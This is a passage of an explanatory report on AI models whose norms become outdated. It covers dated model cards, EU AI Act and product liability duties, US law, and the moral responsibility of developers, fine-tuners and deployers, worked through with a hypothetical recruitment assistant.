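| Second: fine-tuned model | WildChat conversations | 2024 | 2 years |
| Third: model after preference optimisation | HH-RLHF preferences | 2022 | 4 years |

The website would list the model as new, although all of its training material would be at least two years old. The last generation would also have the oldest preferences, because its developer used an older dataset. The stages of a model's training need not follow the order in which people collected the data.

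The middle layer is also older than it looks, because GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers. Any habit that came only from GPT-3.5's pretraining text would be at least five years and four months old.

The model's answers would reflect different stages of its training, depending on the question. Its neutral answer about immigration would come mainly from WildChat, since the preference training hardly changed its stances. Its tone might owe more to HH-RLHF, where the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style. If neither dataset covers who looks after an elderly parent, the model's assumption about that would probably come from Meta's pretraining text.

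### What a model card would need to state

A user can't work out these ages from a release date and the name of a parent. The standard fields that Laufer and colleagues describe include the upload date, and tags can identify the parent model, the licence and the languages. None of the fields they list is a training cutoff. For a user to see the age of each layer, the card would need to give:

- the original base model and the date its pretraining text ended
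- the data used at each later training stage, with the date its collection ended
- the people or models that wrote and judged the answers, with the training cutoff of any such model, including a teacher or reward model
- the same details for every parent, if the model is a merger

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to organise such a record. It represents how a model was made as a diagram in which the points are datasets and saved models, and the arrows are training steps. An arrow can start from several points, since fine-tuning needs both a parent model and a dataset. Each point and arrow can carry notes, such as the location of the data or the exact code version. The project aims to let other people rebuild a model from public materials, but dating every dataset would also show how old each layer of the model's training is.

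Tracing everything back to its source would be impossible because pretraining text comes from countless authors on the web. Lin and colleagues therefore treat well-known public datasets as starting points, and a dated card could do the same.

Few volunteers will research the history of a model they fine-tuned over a weekend. The software that automatically generates model cards could instead copy the training data dates from the parent model's card and add those of the new data. This would work only if the original model's developer had published its cutoff. Otherwise, a user could try to detect the cutoff with *LLMLagBench*, but a model that has been fine-tuned several times might well show more than one.

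## What does the law require of those who supply or use an old model?

None of the laws discussed here requires anyone to keep a model's norms current. Some developers have to document their models, and some businesses will have to monitor, correct or withdraw a system that goes wrong, but a volunteer who fine-tunes a model in their spare time has no general legal duty to publish the dated model card described above. Legal duties arise when a system breaks a specific rule, injures somebody, or treats people worse because of a characteristic such as sex, race or age. An outdated norm can cause a system to do any of these things, but most do not.

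The rules are well documented, especially in the European Union. But how they apply to outdated norms is mostly inference, because the cases described below concern other kinds of fault.

### What model developers owe in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets those rules. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission's interpretation matters a great deal because the Commission alone enforces these rules.

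A developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, and must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Because these duties concern paperwork, a developer can fully meet them with a model whose norms are ten years old, as long as the documents describe it accurately.

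Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" for as long as the model is in use. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risks include serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An outdated norm may therefore not count, even in a model with hundreds of millions of users, because a small, old model can be just as prejudiced as a large, new one.

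A model may also leave this group as it ages. The European Commission expects the standard for the most advanced models to rise over time, and a developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if the Commission placed its model in the group by its own decision. The duty of continuous monitoring could therefore end around the time the model's norms start to look outdated.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, if they cannot do so for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would take disproportionate effort. Developers must disclose and justify these gaps. This concession mainly concerns copyright and training data records, but it shows that the rules are far from requiring developers to update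 old models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 were retired before the 2027 deadline, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o before it too. Downloadable models from the same years have no retirement date, so their developers will still have to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would end the use of a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it would remove the official download page, but copies would probably remain available elsewhere, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

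### When a fine-tuner becomes the developer

The original developer's duties cover the changes it makes or commissions. When someone else modifies a model, the European Commission treats them as the developer of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

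Few fine-tuners come near this threshold. Suppose the hypothetical bank fine-tunes a model that its developer trained on 3 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the bank would have to use more than 1 trillion tokens of its own to cross the threshold. If it used 50 million tokens of customer letters, that would be one twenty-thousandth of the amount needed.

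A fine-tuner who cannot find or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

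This is reasonable for a small company, but it can leave much of a model's history unrecorded. If every fine-tuner in a family of three or four generations falls below the threshold, none of them has to document what they added. Even a fine-tuner above the threshold has to document only the modification, not the age of the original model's pretraining text.

The threshold is also more likely to affect thorough updates than superficial ones. Someone who continued a model's pretraining on an enormous collection of recent text might refresh many of its norms and would take on a developer's duties, while someone who fine-tuned it on last month's invoices would refresh almost none of them and take on no such duties. However, cost is probably a much greater obstacle to continued pretraining than the paperwork.

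### Lighter rules for free models

Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the documentation for regulators and businesses, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training material. The rationale for the exemption is that publishing the weights, the model's design and instructions for its use makes the model transparent. But the weights don't show when the training data was cut off or whose preferences shaped the model's behaviour.

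Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research, charge for commercial use, or require a separate licence from companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama licences have included this last condition.

The exemption could discourage clauses like the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence about using the latest version. The Commission says a free licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from conditions on attribution and redistribution and proportionate safety terms. A publisher could argue that its clause is a safety term, or that it is too mild to be a restriction. If neither argument succeeded, a developer that tried to move people off an old model would have more duties than one that did not.

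Separate rules apply to complete AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program for ranking job applicants. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, it does not apply to free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or are subject to the transparency rules.

### High-risk systems

The Act's strongest duties apply to high-risk systems, and they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

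This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to update, warn and withdraw, but it depends on a breach, and a change in public opinion is not a breach. The provider of the program that marks job applicants down for years spent caring for children doesn't have to act just because most employers come to see this as unfair. It probably does have to act if the program puts women at an unlawful disadvantage, because the Act requires providers to look for and correct biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination.

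Deployers have duties too, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities, and stop using it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Tying monitoring to the instructions is a weakness, because staff whose manual covers only accuracy and technical faults may never check whether the system's judgements still suit the people it affects.

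These duties are less useful for old systems because of the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market. The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer that keeps using an exempt program doesn't have to monitor it under the Act either.

An old model in a new system gets no such exemption. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes another party the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose that in January 2028 an employer starts using a general chatbot built on a 2023 open-weight model to rank applicants. The employer becomes the provider and has to meet all the requirements, although the weights are more than four years old.

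The original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving access for testing. A provider that knew its system's norms were out of date might have to disclose this. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and a company can easily add that statement to its terms.

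The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its model's supplier that specifies what information and technical access the provider will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Union added fines for breaking this rule in the 2026 Omnibus. An employer may find it hard to get such an agreement from a developer that uploaded the weights years ago and has since lost interest.

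Most business chatbots are not high-risk. A bank that uses an assistant to write to customers has no duty under these rules to check how the assistant addresses them. The European Union now lets deployers process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to look for certain harmful biases, but the same provision states that it "does not create any obligation" to do so.

### When old systems do have to change

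Lawmakers can impose changes on existing systems, and the Omnibus does so twice. Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, regardless of when the developer froze the model.

The other change follows a shift in norms. The original Act did not ban AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A new ban covers these systems and those that produce child sexual abuse material, and it applies from 2 December 2026. The European Union explained the ban by pointing to technological and societal developments since the Act was adopted. The exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

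For developers, the ban covers systems intended for such images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce them. If people get around the safeguards, a developer should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The Omnibus mentions open-source release as an example. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block a request, but the publisher of downloadable weights has fewer options. It is unclear how much the ban requires of someone who released a model years before it took effect.

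The rules for users are simpler. A business breaks the ban if it uses an image generator of any age to make these pictures, but not if it uses the same copy to draw landscapes. The Act's duties don't cover individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, though other laws, including criminal law, may forbid what they do.

### Product liability for missing updates

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that go on the market after that date, so a chatbot sold in 2025 stays under the old rules.

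According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Under the new directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and the product was still within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates.

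A hosted model's provider and a phone maker that still sends updates remain responsible for safety problems that develop after the sale. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have downloaded, so a court would probably judge the model by the standards in place when it was released.

The directive makes manufacturers pay if the lack of an update injures somebody, but it doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. Recital 31, an introductory paragraph of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, gives the example of damage caused by missing security updates. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so an injured user would have to show more than that the manufacturer had released a model with newer norms.

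Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a carmaker sold a car with a built-in assistant in 2027 and never substantially modified it, someone injured because of the assistant in 2040 would usually be too late to claim.

The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that property used for both private and professional purposes is now covered. Injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify for compensation on their own. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical cases.

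| What an outdated assistant does | Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a customer by the wrong title | Offence | No |
| Ranks a mother lower for a career break | A lost job | No, though discrimination law may help |
| Tells a user that seeking help for depression is weak | Possibly a medically recognised illness | Perhaps, if the user can prove the cause |
| Advises parents to put a baby to sleep on its front, as many once did | Injury or death | Perhaps |

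Even the last case is uncertain, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old rules that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a painful skin reaction. A manufacturer might argue that a chatbot's advice is also just information. Courts will have to decide between that argument and the reply that the software itself produces the advice, so bad advice is a fault in how the product works.

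Free and open-source software is excluded if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model therefore does not face these claims. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its other services. A business that builds a volunteer's model into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the free part. According to EUbusiness, whoever upgrades a product outside the original manufacturer's control should be liable for the modified version. This could apply to a company that fine-tunes a model and resells it.

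### Discrimination claims

Discrimination law is the most direct legal way to challenge an outdated norm, because it deals with how people are treated and doesn't require a physical injury. A norm that was legal when a developer trained a system can become illegal while the system is in use.

Car insurance provides a real example. EU law used to let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that it would be invalid from 21 December 2012. Until that date, a pricing formula that charged young men more than young women could be lawful. After it, using the same formula for new contracts was unlawful, even with the same statistics. Any fixed system, including a language model, could become unlawful to use in the same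 way.

Insurers had almost 22 months to change their formulas, and they were responsible because they set the prices. Discrimination law usually works this way. The claim is against the employer, landlord or other business that treated the person badly, and it is generally no defence that the software came from somebody else or that its maker had stopped updating it.

In one American case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant who had become suspicious applied twice with different dates of birth and got an interview only with the more recent one. In 2023 the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case. Congress had banned age discrimination in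 employment in 1967, so the alleged rule was already decades out of date when the software was programmed.

A language model would rarely apply such a clear rule. It might instead comment slightly less favourably on older applicants, and one person could hardly detect that by applying twice. EU law helps to some extent, because a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Once a claimant establishes facts suggesting discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also request documentation kept under the AI Act.

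Software suppliers may also be liable. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's claims against Workday, a recruitment software supplier, to proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers.

Many outdated norms fall outside discrimination law as well. An assistant that treats working from home as unprofessional gives old-fashioned advice, but remote workers are not a protected group. If it gives that advice only to men, the employer using it may have to defend a discrimination claim.

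### The duty to warn in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law. Many states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale, although they define it differently and some courts reject it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of case law, would expect a seller to warn when four conditions hold:

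- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

A hosted provider could usually satisfy the conditions about reaching people, since it has its customers' contact details. The developer of an open-weight model often couldn't, so a notice on the download page might be the most a court could reasonably expect. For most outdated norms, the duty wouldn't arise anyway because the first condition wouldn't be met. An old-fashioned form of address, for example, poses no substantial risk of harm.

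The *Restatement* limits liability even more narrowly for recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly.

American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. An outdated norm looks more like an idea than a defect, so this distinction would probably make a claim over outdated norms harder.

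Recent legislation doesn't create a duty to maintain old models. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law also applies to a business running a model that its developer has abandoned, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It is aimed at unsafe design and inadequate warnings, so it would affect outdated norms only where they caused harm in one of those ways.

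### Who has to do what

In the table, "None" means the laws discussed above impose no such duty on that party. The entries for high-risk systems apply once the EU's deadlines have passed and do not cover exempt older systems.

| Party | Update | Warn | Monitor | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model (EU) | None for the model; the documentation must stay current | Must document the model for businesses that build on it | Only for systemic risks | If the Commission requires it |
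| Developer of a free, open-source model without systemic risk (EU) | None | None | None | If the Commission requires it, though copies remain |
| Fine-tuner below the one-third threshold (EU) | None | None | None | None |
| Provider of a high-risk system (EU) | Must correct a breach of the Act, unless it withdraws the system | Must tell distributors and deployers about a breach | Yes | If it doesn't correct a breach |
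| Deployer of a high-risk system (EU) | None | Must report risks to the provider and authorities | Yes | Must stop using a system that presents a risk |
| Deployer of any other system | None, but liable for discrimination | None | None | None, but liable for discrimination |
| Manufacturer under the EU's product liability directive | None, but liable for injuries caused by missing safety updates while it controls the product | None after sale | None | None |
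| Seller of a product (US) | None | In many states, about substantial risks to people it can reach | None specific to AI | Only if the government orders a recall |

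## Who ought to keep a model's norms current?

Most of the people and companies in a model's history have no legal duty to keep its norms current, though they may have a moral one. The work on this question is mostly philosophical argument, plus some interviews with engineers about their responsibilities. None of it measures how norms age. Even the facts about who supplies what to whom are incomplete, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on relationships between the organisations as relatively underdeveloped.

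### An assistant that distrusts job-hoppers

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an open-weight model in 2023. A volunteer fine-tunes it to write in a businesslike style and uploads the result. In 2024 a contractor downloads the volunteer's version and fine-tunes it again on 3,000 notes that a small firm's managers have written about job applicants since 2010. The contractor then builds it into a program that summarises applications and suggests whom to interview. The firm pays for the program once and runs it on its own computer. The firm's recruiter still uses the program every week in 2031.

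The assistant treats frequent job changes as a sign of disloyalty. If an applicant has had four jobs in six years, it suggests interviewing someone else first. Most managers at the firm would have agreed in 2024. By 2031 most staff think changing jobs is a normal way to get better pay, and many have done it themselves. Suppose the rule puts no legally protected group at a disadvantage, so nobody has a legal duty to change it. Applicants still lose interviews because of a view that most of the firm no longer holds.

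The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed a classification of value changes in *Design for value change* (2018). Researchers who study how to build values into products had paid little attention to how those values might change once the products were in use. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, distinguishes five kinds of change. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in energy technology. An existing value can become relevant to a product, as health did to wind turbines after studies linked their noise to health problems. A value can also gain or lose priority, take on a different meaning, or lead to different design requirements.

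The firm's staff still value loyalty, but its meaning seems to have changed. In 2024 the managers meant staying for many years, and the staff now mean working well and giving proper notice. Telling the assistant to ignore loyalty would be a poor fix, because it would then also ignore that an applicant had walked out on three employers without notice. Whoever fixes the assistant has to understand the firm as well as the software.

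### Who caused the outdated advice?

Philosophers call a duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* (Malmqvist, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to drug residues in rivers, to which drug companies, regulators, doctors, patients and water companies all contribute. The paper lists the usual reasons for giving someone this duty: they were at fault, innocently helped cause the problem, have a special relationship with those affected, or are especially able to improve matters.

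Making people fix what they broke seems fair, but it is hard to do when every contribution depends on the others. A patient's medicine can pollute a river only if a company makes the drug and a doctor prescribes it. Malmqvist and colleagues call this the indeterminacy problem. Likewise, the contractor in the recruitment case would have had nothing to fine-tune without the developer's model, and the firm would have had no program without the contractor.

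If someone has kept a copy of a downloadable model from each stage of its training, an investigator can compare the copies to estimate where a norm came from. Suppose the investigator writes 100 pairs of job applications that differ only in the number of previous jobs. The developer's model ranks the applicant with more jobs lower in 20 pairs, the volunteer's version in 22, and the contractor's in 75. Most of the effect then comes from the contractor's training. But the contractor used notes written by the firm's own managers, so the firm supplied the norm.

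The advice was current in 2024 and became outdated because the staff's views changed and nobody updated the assistant, so the cause is partly an omission. Malmqvist and colleagues point out that omissions mostly count as causes when someone has failed to meet an existing obligation. We therefore can't say who caused the problem by not updating the assistant until we know who ought to have updated it. The history can show who put a norm into a model, but it can't by itself settle who should have kept it current.

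### Who can fix it?

The developer and the volunteer can publish a newer model, but only the firm can install it. The contractor could retrain the assistant if the contractor is still in business and the firm pays. The firm can switch off the suggestions today, but it probably has no one on staff who can retrain a model. The recruiter can overrule the suggestions one at a time.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who tended to believe that control over a system's effects increases as the work gets closer to a particular use. One engineer, who tested translation systems, said the final responsibility lies with the client who deploys the service. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and cannot stop a customer from turning a pipe into a gun barrel.

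The engineers closest to users also passed responsibility on. A technical lead whose company built virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers. If everyone reasons this way, responsibility ends up with someone who has little power to act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

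Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that those closest to a problem generally cannot influence the system's design. They wrote mainly about hosted services. The firm in the example has more control than the typical customer they describe because it holds the weights, but it has no provider to maintain the service.

### Who can know about it?

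No party starts with all three facts needed to discover the problem: when the training material dates from, that the staff's views have changed, and that the assistant still acts on their old views.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant in a supply chain can't see. It is usually only one or two steps away. The developer knows when its training text ended but has never heard of the firm, and the contractor knew what the assistant was for in 2024 but not what the staff would think in 2031. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers may not warn others of a risk because they want to protect commercial secrets, because they are unaware of it, or because it appears only when several parties' work is combined.

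The firm can ask its staff what they think, but the assistant's behaviour is harder to notice. If 12 of the firm's 60 applications a year come from people who change jobs often, the recruiter sees about one such application a month, and each of the assistant's suggestions may look reasonable on its own. The applicants don't know why they were passed over, so they are unlikely to complain.

van de Poel and Sand ask how far people can be responsible for risks that they cannot control or foresee. In this case the ignorance was only partial. Nobody could have known in 2024 that this particular norm would change, but everyone could have expected some norm in a recruitment tool to change eventually. That largely excuses the contractor for using the managers' notes. It is a weaker excuse for supplying the program without a date on its training data or any plan to check it.

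### Who profits from it?

The firm saves recruitment time every year. The contractor earned one fee in 2024. The developer may have gained customers for its other services, and the volunteer probably gained nothing.

Malmqvist and colleagues do not list profit among their reasons, and profit alone is a weak reason to make a party responsible for keeping a model's norms current. The electricity company also earns money whenever the assistant runs, and nobody would expect it to review the advice. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay among parties who already have some connection to the problem. Cobbe and colleagues worry that rules directed only at those who use a system will protect the companies that control its production and benefit financially. The legal scholarship website Jotwell published a review of their paper that mentions arguments for strict liability, which makes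 a party pay for harm even if it was not careless.

| Party | Caused it? | Can fix it? | Can know about it? | Profits from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Slightly, through the original model | Can only publish newer models | Knows the training dates, not the use | Perhaps indirectly |
| Volunteer (fine-tuner) | Hardly | Can only publish newer versions | Knows what they added, not the use | No |
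| Contractor (fine-tuner and integrator) | Largely, by training on old notes | Yes, if still in business and paid | Knows the data and the original purpose | Earned one fee |
| Firm (deployer) | Supplied the notes and keeps using the program | Can stop the advice but needs help to retrain | Can ask staff and test the program | Yes, every year |
| Recruiter (user) | Acts on the suggestions | Can overrule each one | Sees single cases, not the pattern | Saves effort |

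### The problem of many hands

Everyone in the case has a reasonable excuse, yet applicants are losing interviews. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, was one of the first to describe it, according to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A later book that van de Poel co-wrote, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, describes it as a case where a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. That description fits a government department better than the recruitment case, because the developer, the volunteer and the firm never formed a group.

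Braham and van Hees distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The assistant's advice looks more like a case of fragmentation. The contractor is responsible for leaving no record of the notes, and the firm is responsible for not checking the program in seven years.

Researchers disagree about whether such gaps in responsibility are avoidable. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that cross organisational boundaries among the conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. *Diffused responsibility*, which concerns clinical software, argues that gaps appear when people manage shared responsibility badly, so better management can prevent them. The second view is more convincing for ageing norms because the parties can foresee the task. Even if it is impossible in 2031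 to decide who is to blame, the contractor and the firm could easily have agreed in 2024 who would check the assistant each year.

### A continuing duty on developers

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers keep working on a product throughout its life, monitoring how the relevant values change and altering the product if necessary. Developers usually know the most about their models, and the large companies among them can best afford the work. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, Van de Poel said that companies were building generative AI so quickly that they hardly had time to consider values, let alone changing ones. A duty to maintain released models might make companies slow down.

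But the same duty would be unreasonable for volunteers. Malmqvist and colleagues argue that it is a problem to assign responsibility to people who can't reduce their contribution, or can do so only with excessive burden. Someone who had to maintain a weekend project forever would probably never share it. It would be fairer to ask volunteers to say on the download page when they have stopped maintaining a model.

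Compulsory updates would also give a few companies great influence over norms. Cobbe and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI supply chains were consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If every assistant had to adopt its developer's latest norms, one company's view of job-hopping could reach thousands of employers at once, including some in countries where people see the matter differently. The firm's old norm at least came from its own managers. A model that is never updated still contains its developer's earlier choices, but the developer could offer a newer model, explain how its advice differs, and let users decide whether to switch. Developers of hosted models can already change norms silently.

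Some communities have good reasons to want a model that doesn't change. A religious order might want answers based on its settled teaching, and speakers of a disappearing dialect might want to preserve their grandparents' ways of speaking and giving advice. A downloaded model would suit them, though *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that others may be unable to monitor a model that runs on its owner's hardware.

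The legitimacy of keeping an old norm depends largely on whether the people it affects have accepted it. Members of the order presumably know whose teaching they are consulting and can ask someone else. Applicants to the firm have accepted nothing and may not know that the assistant exists. The community has a weaker claim to keep an old norm when its children use the model, because they did not choose it either.

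### Building products that others can update

If the original makers can't maintain a model forever, they can still make the job easier for someone else. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest three strategies:

- An adaptable product lets people change its settings or parts. The contractor could have kept the rule about job history in an editable list instead of training it into the weights.
- A product that is flexible in use can serve different purposes without alteration. The program could summarise applications and let the recruiter choose whether to see a ranking.
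- A product with value robustness remains good enough when people's values change. Its designers describe several possible sets of values and choose the design with the best average score, instead of the one that best suits current values.

The table applies the third strategy to two versions of the recruitment program. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| Design | Loyalty means long service | Loyalty means good work and proper notice | Loyalty does not matter | Average |
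|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by job history | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Summarises applications without ranking them | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |

A contractor who considered only the managers' views in 2024 would choose the ranking, while one who gave all three possibilities equal weight would choose the summary. But the method depends on someone thinking of the right possibilities and judging how likely they are. If the contractor thought the old meaning of loyalty was three times as likely to last as either alternative, both designs would score 6.4.

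### Periodic review by the deployer

A firm that uses an AI model to rank job applications could review the model once a year, and the review could take an afternoon. The firm could ask its staff what they now expect of applicants, then have the model rank 20 pairs of applications that differ only in job history. If the rankings conflicted with the staff's answers, the firm could stop using the model's rankings until it found a replacement.

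One objection is that a deployer may not know that a norm has changed. This is a good reason to require checks on a fixed schedule, so that the firm has to look even if nothing seems wrong. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend large surveys such as the World Values Survey and a tool called ValueMonitor, which traces values in written sources. Both are probably too general to show what a small firm's staff think about job-hopping, but they could alert a trade association to a wider change. The firm would also have to choose carefully which norms to test, because it can't compare pairs of applications for a norm that nobody has thought to question.

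Another objection is that this duty falls on one of the weakest parties. Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the EU's AI Act because it could have made users responsible for aspects of a system's production that they could not control. A duty of review should therefore be limited to what a deployer can do, which is to compare the program's advice with current expectations and stop using advice it can't defend. The deployer would not have to retrain the model or explain how the developer made it.

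### Shared duties by contract

Widder and Nafus suggest backing a model's documentation with contractual obligations and encouraging customers to ask suppliers difficult questions, as buyers of physical goods often do. In 2024 the firm and the contractor could have agreed on yearly checks for five years, a price for retraining, and a handover of the data and saved models if the contractor closed. This would have prevented much of the responsibility gap.

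But contracts bind only the people who make them, and the developer and the volunteer never dealt with the firm. A licence on a download page is a poor substitute, as the request in Stable Diffusion's licence that users run the latest version suggests. Cobbe and colleagues add that large providers typically offer smaller customers non-negotiable standard contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use the service. A small firm is more likely to get useful terms from a local contractor than from a large provider, but the contractor is also more likely to have closed by 2031.

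### No duty beyond disclosure

Some people think developers and fine-tuners should only have to describe what they made and when. This approach respects the freedom of people who download a model, requires little work from volunteers, and gives no company control over anyone else's norms. One open-source contributor told Widder and Nafus that developers "can't control what people do".

Disclosure alone doesn't change the recruitment assistant, and it can become a formality. Widder and Nafus found that engineers often treated documentation as unimportant, and one team had given its first model card to a contractor. They suggest letting each party add to the card as the model passes from one to the next. In the example, this would produce the kind of dated card described earlier, and the firm could add the result of each annual test. Without the card, the firm can't judge how old the assistant's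 norms are.

### Which duties hold on every ground?

Any one of several grounds gives the firm a duty to review the assistant. The firm supplied the notes and keeps the assistant running, it can switch the suggestions off, it is best placed to learn what its staff think, and it benefits from the assistant every year. If the firm finds that the assistant's advice is outdated, the same grounds support a duty to stop following that advice.

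All four grounds also support asking commercial developers and contractors to disclose the dates and sources of their training material. They contributed to the model, can easily record the information, know things that others would struggle to discover, and earned something from the work. Volunteers made no profit, but the other three grounds still apply to them, and disclosure takes only a few lines on a web page.

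A continuing duty to produce newer models depends on the premise, which many people would dispute, that releasing something creates a lasting obligation even after its maker loses control of it. Developers can't update copies that others have downloaded, which counts against this premise, and profit supports it only while the developer still earns money from the model. The argument for such a duty is much stronger for a hosted model, because its provider still controls it and earns money from it.

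People also disagree about who should pay for a replacement. Malmqvist and colleagues separate who should do the work from who should pay for it. Their preferred approach to drug pollution combines accountability for causing the problem with the ability to pay for solving it. It favours better wastewater treatment, paid for by water consumers or taxpayers, although the treatment plants did not put the drugs in the water. If replacing the assistant costs €6,000, the firm should arrange it on any view. If payment depends on causation, the firm would share the bill with the contractor. If it depends on continuing profit, the firm would pay it all, and if it depends on ability to pay, a large contractor might pay most of it.

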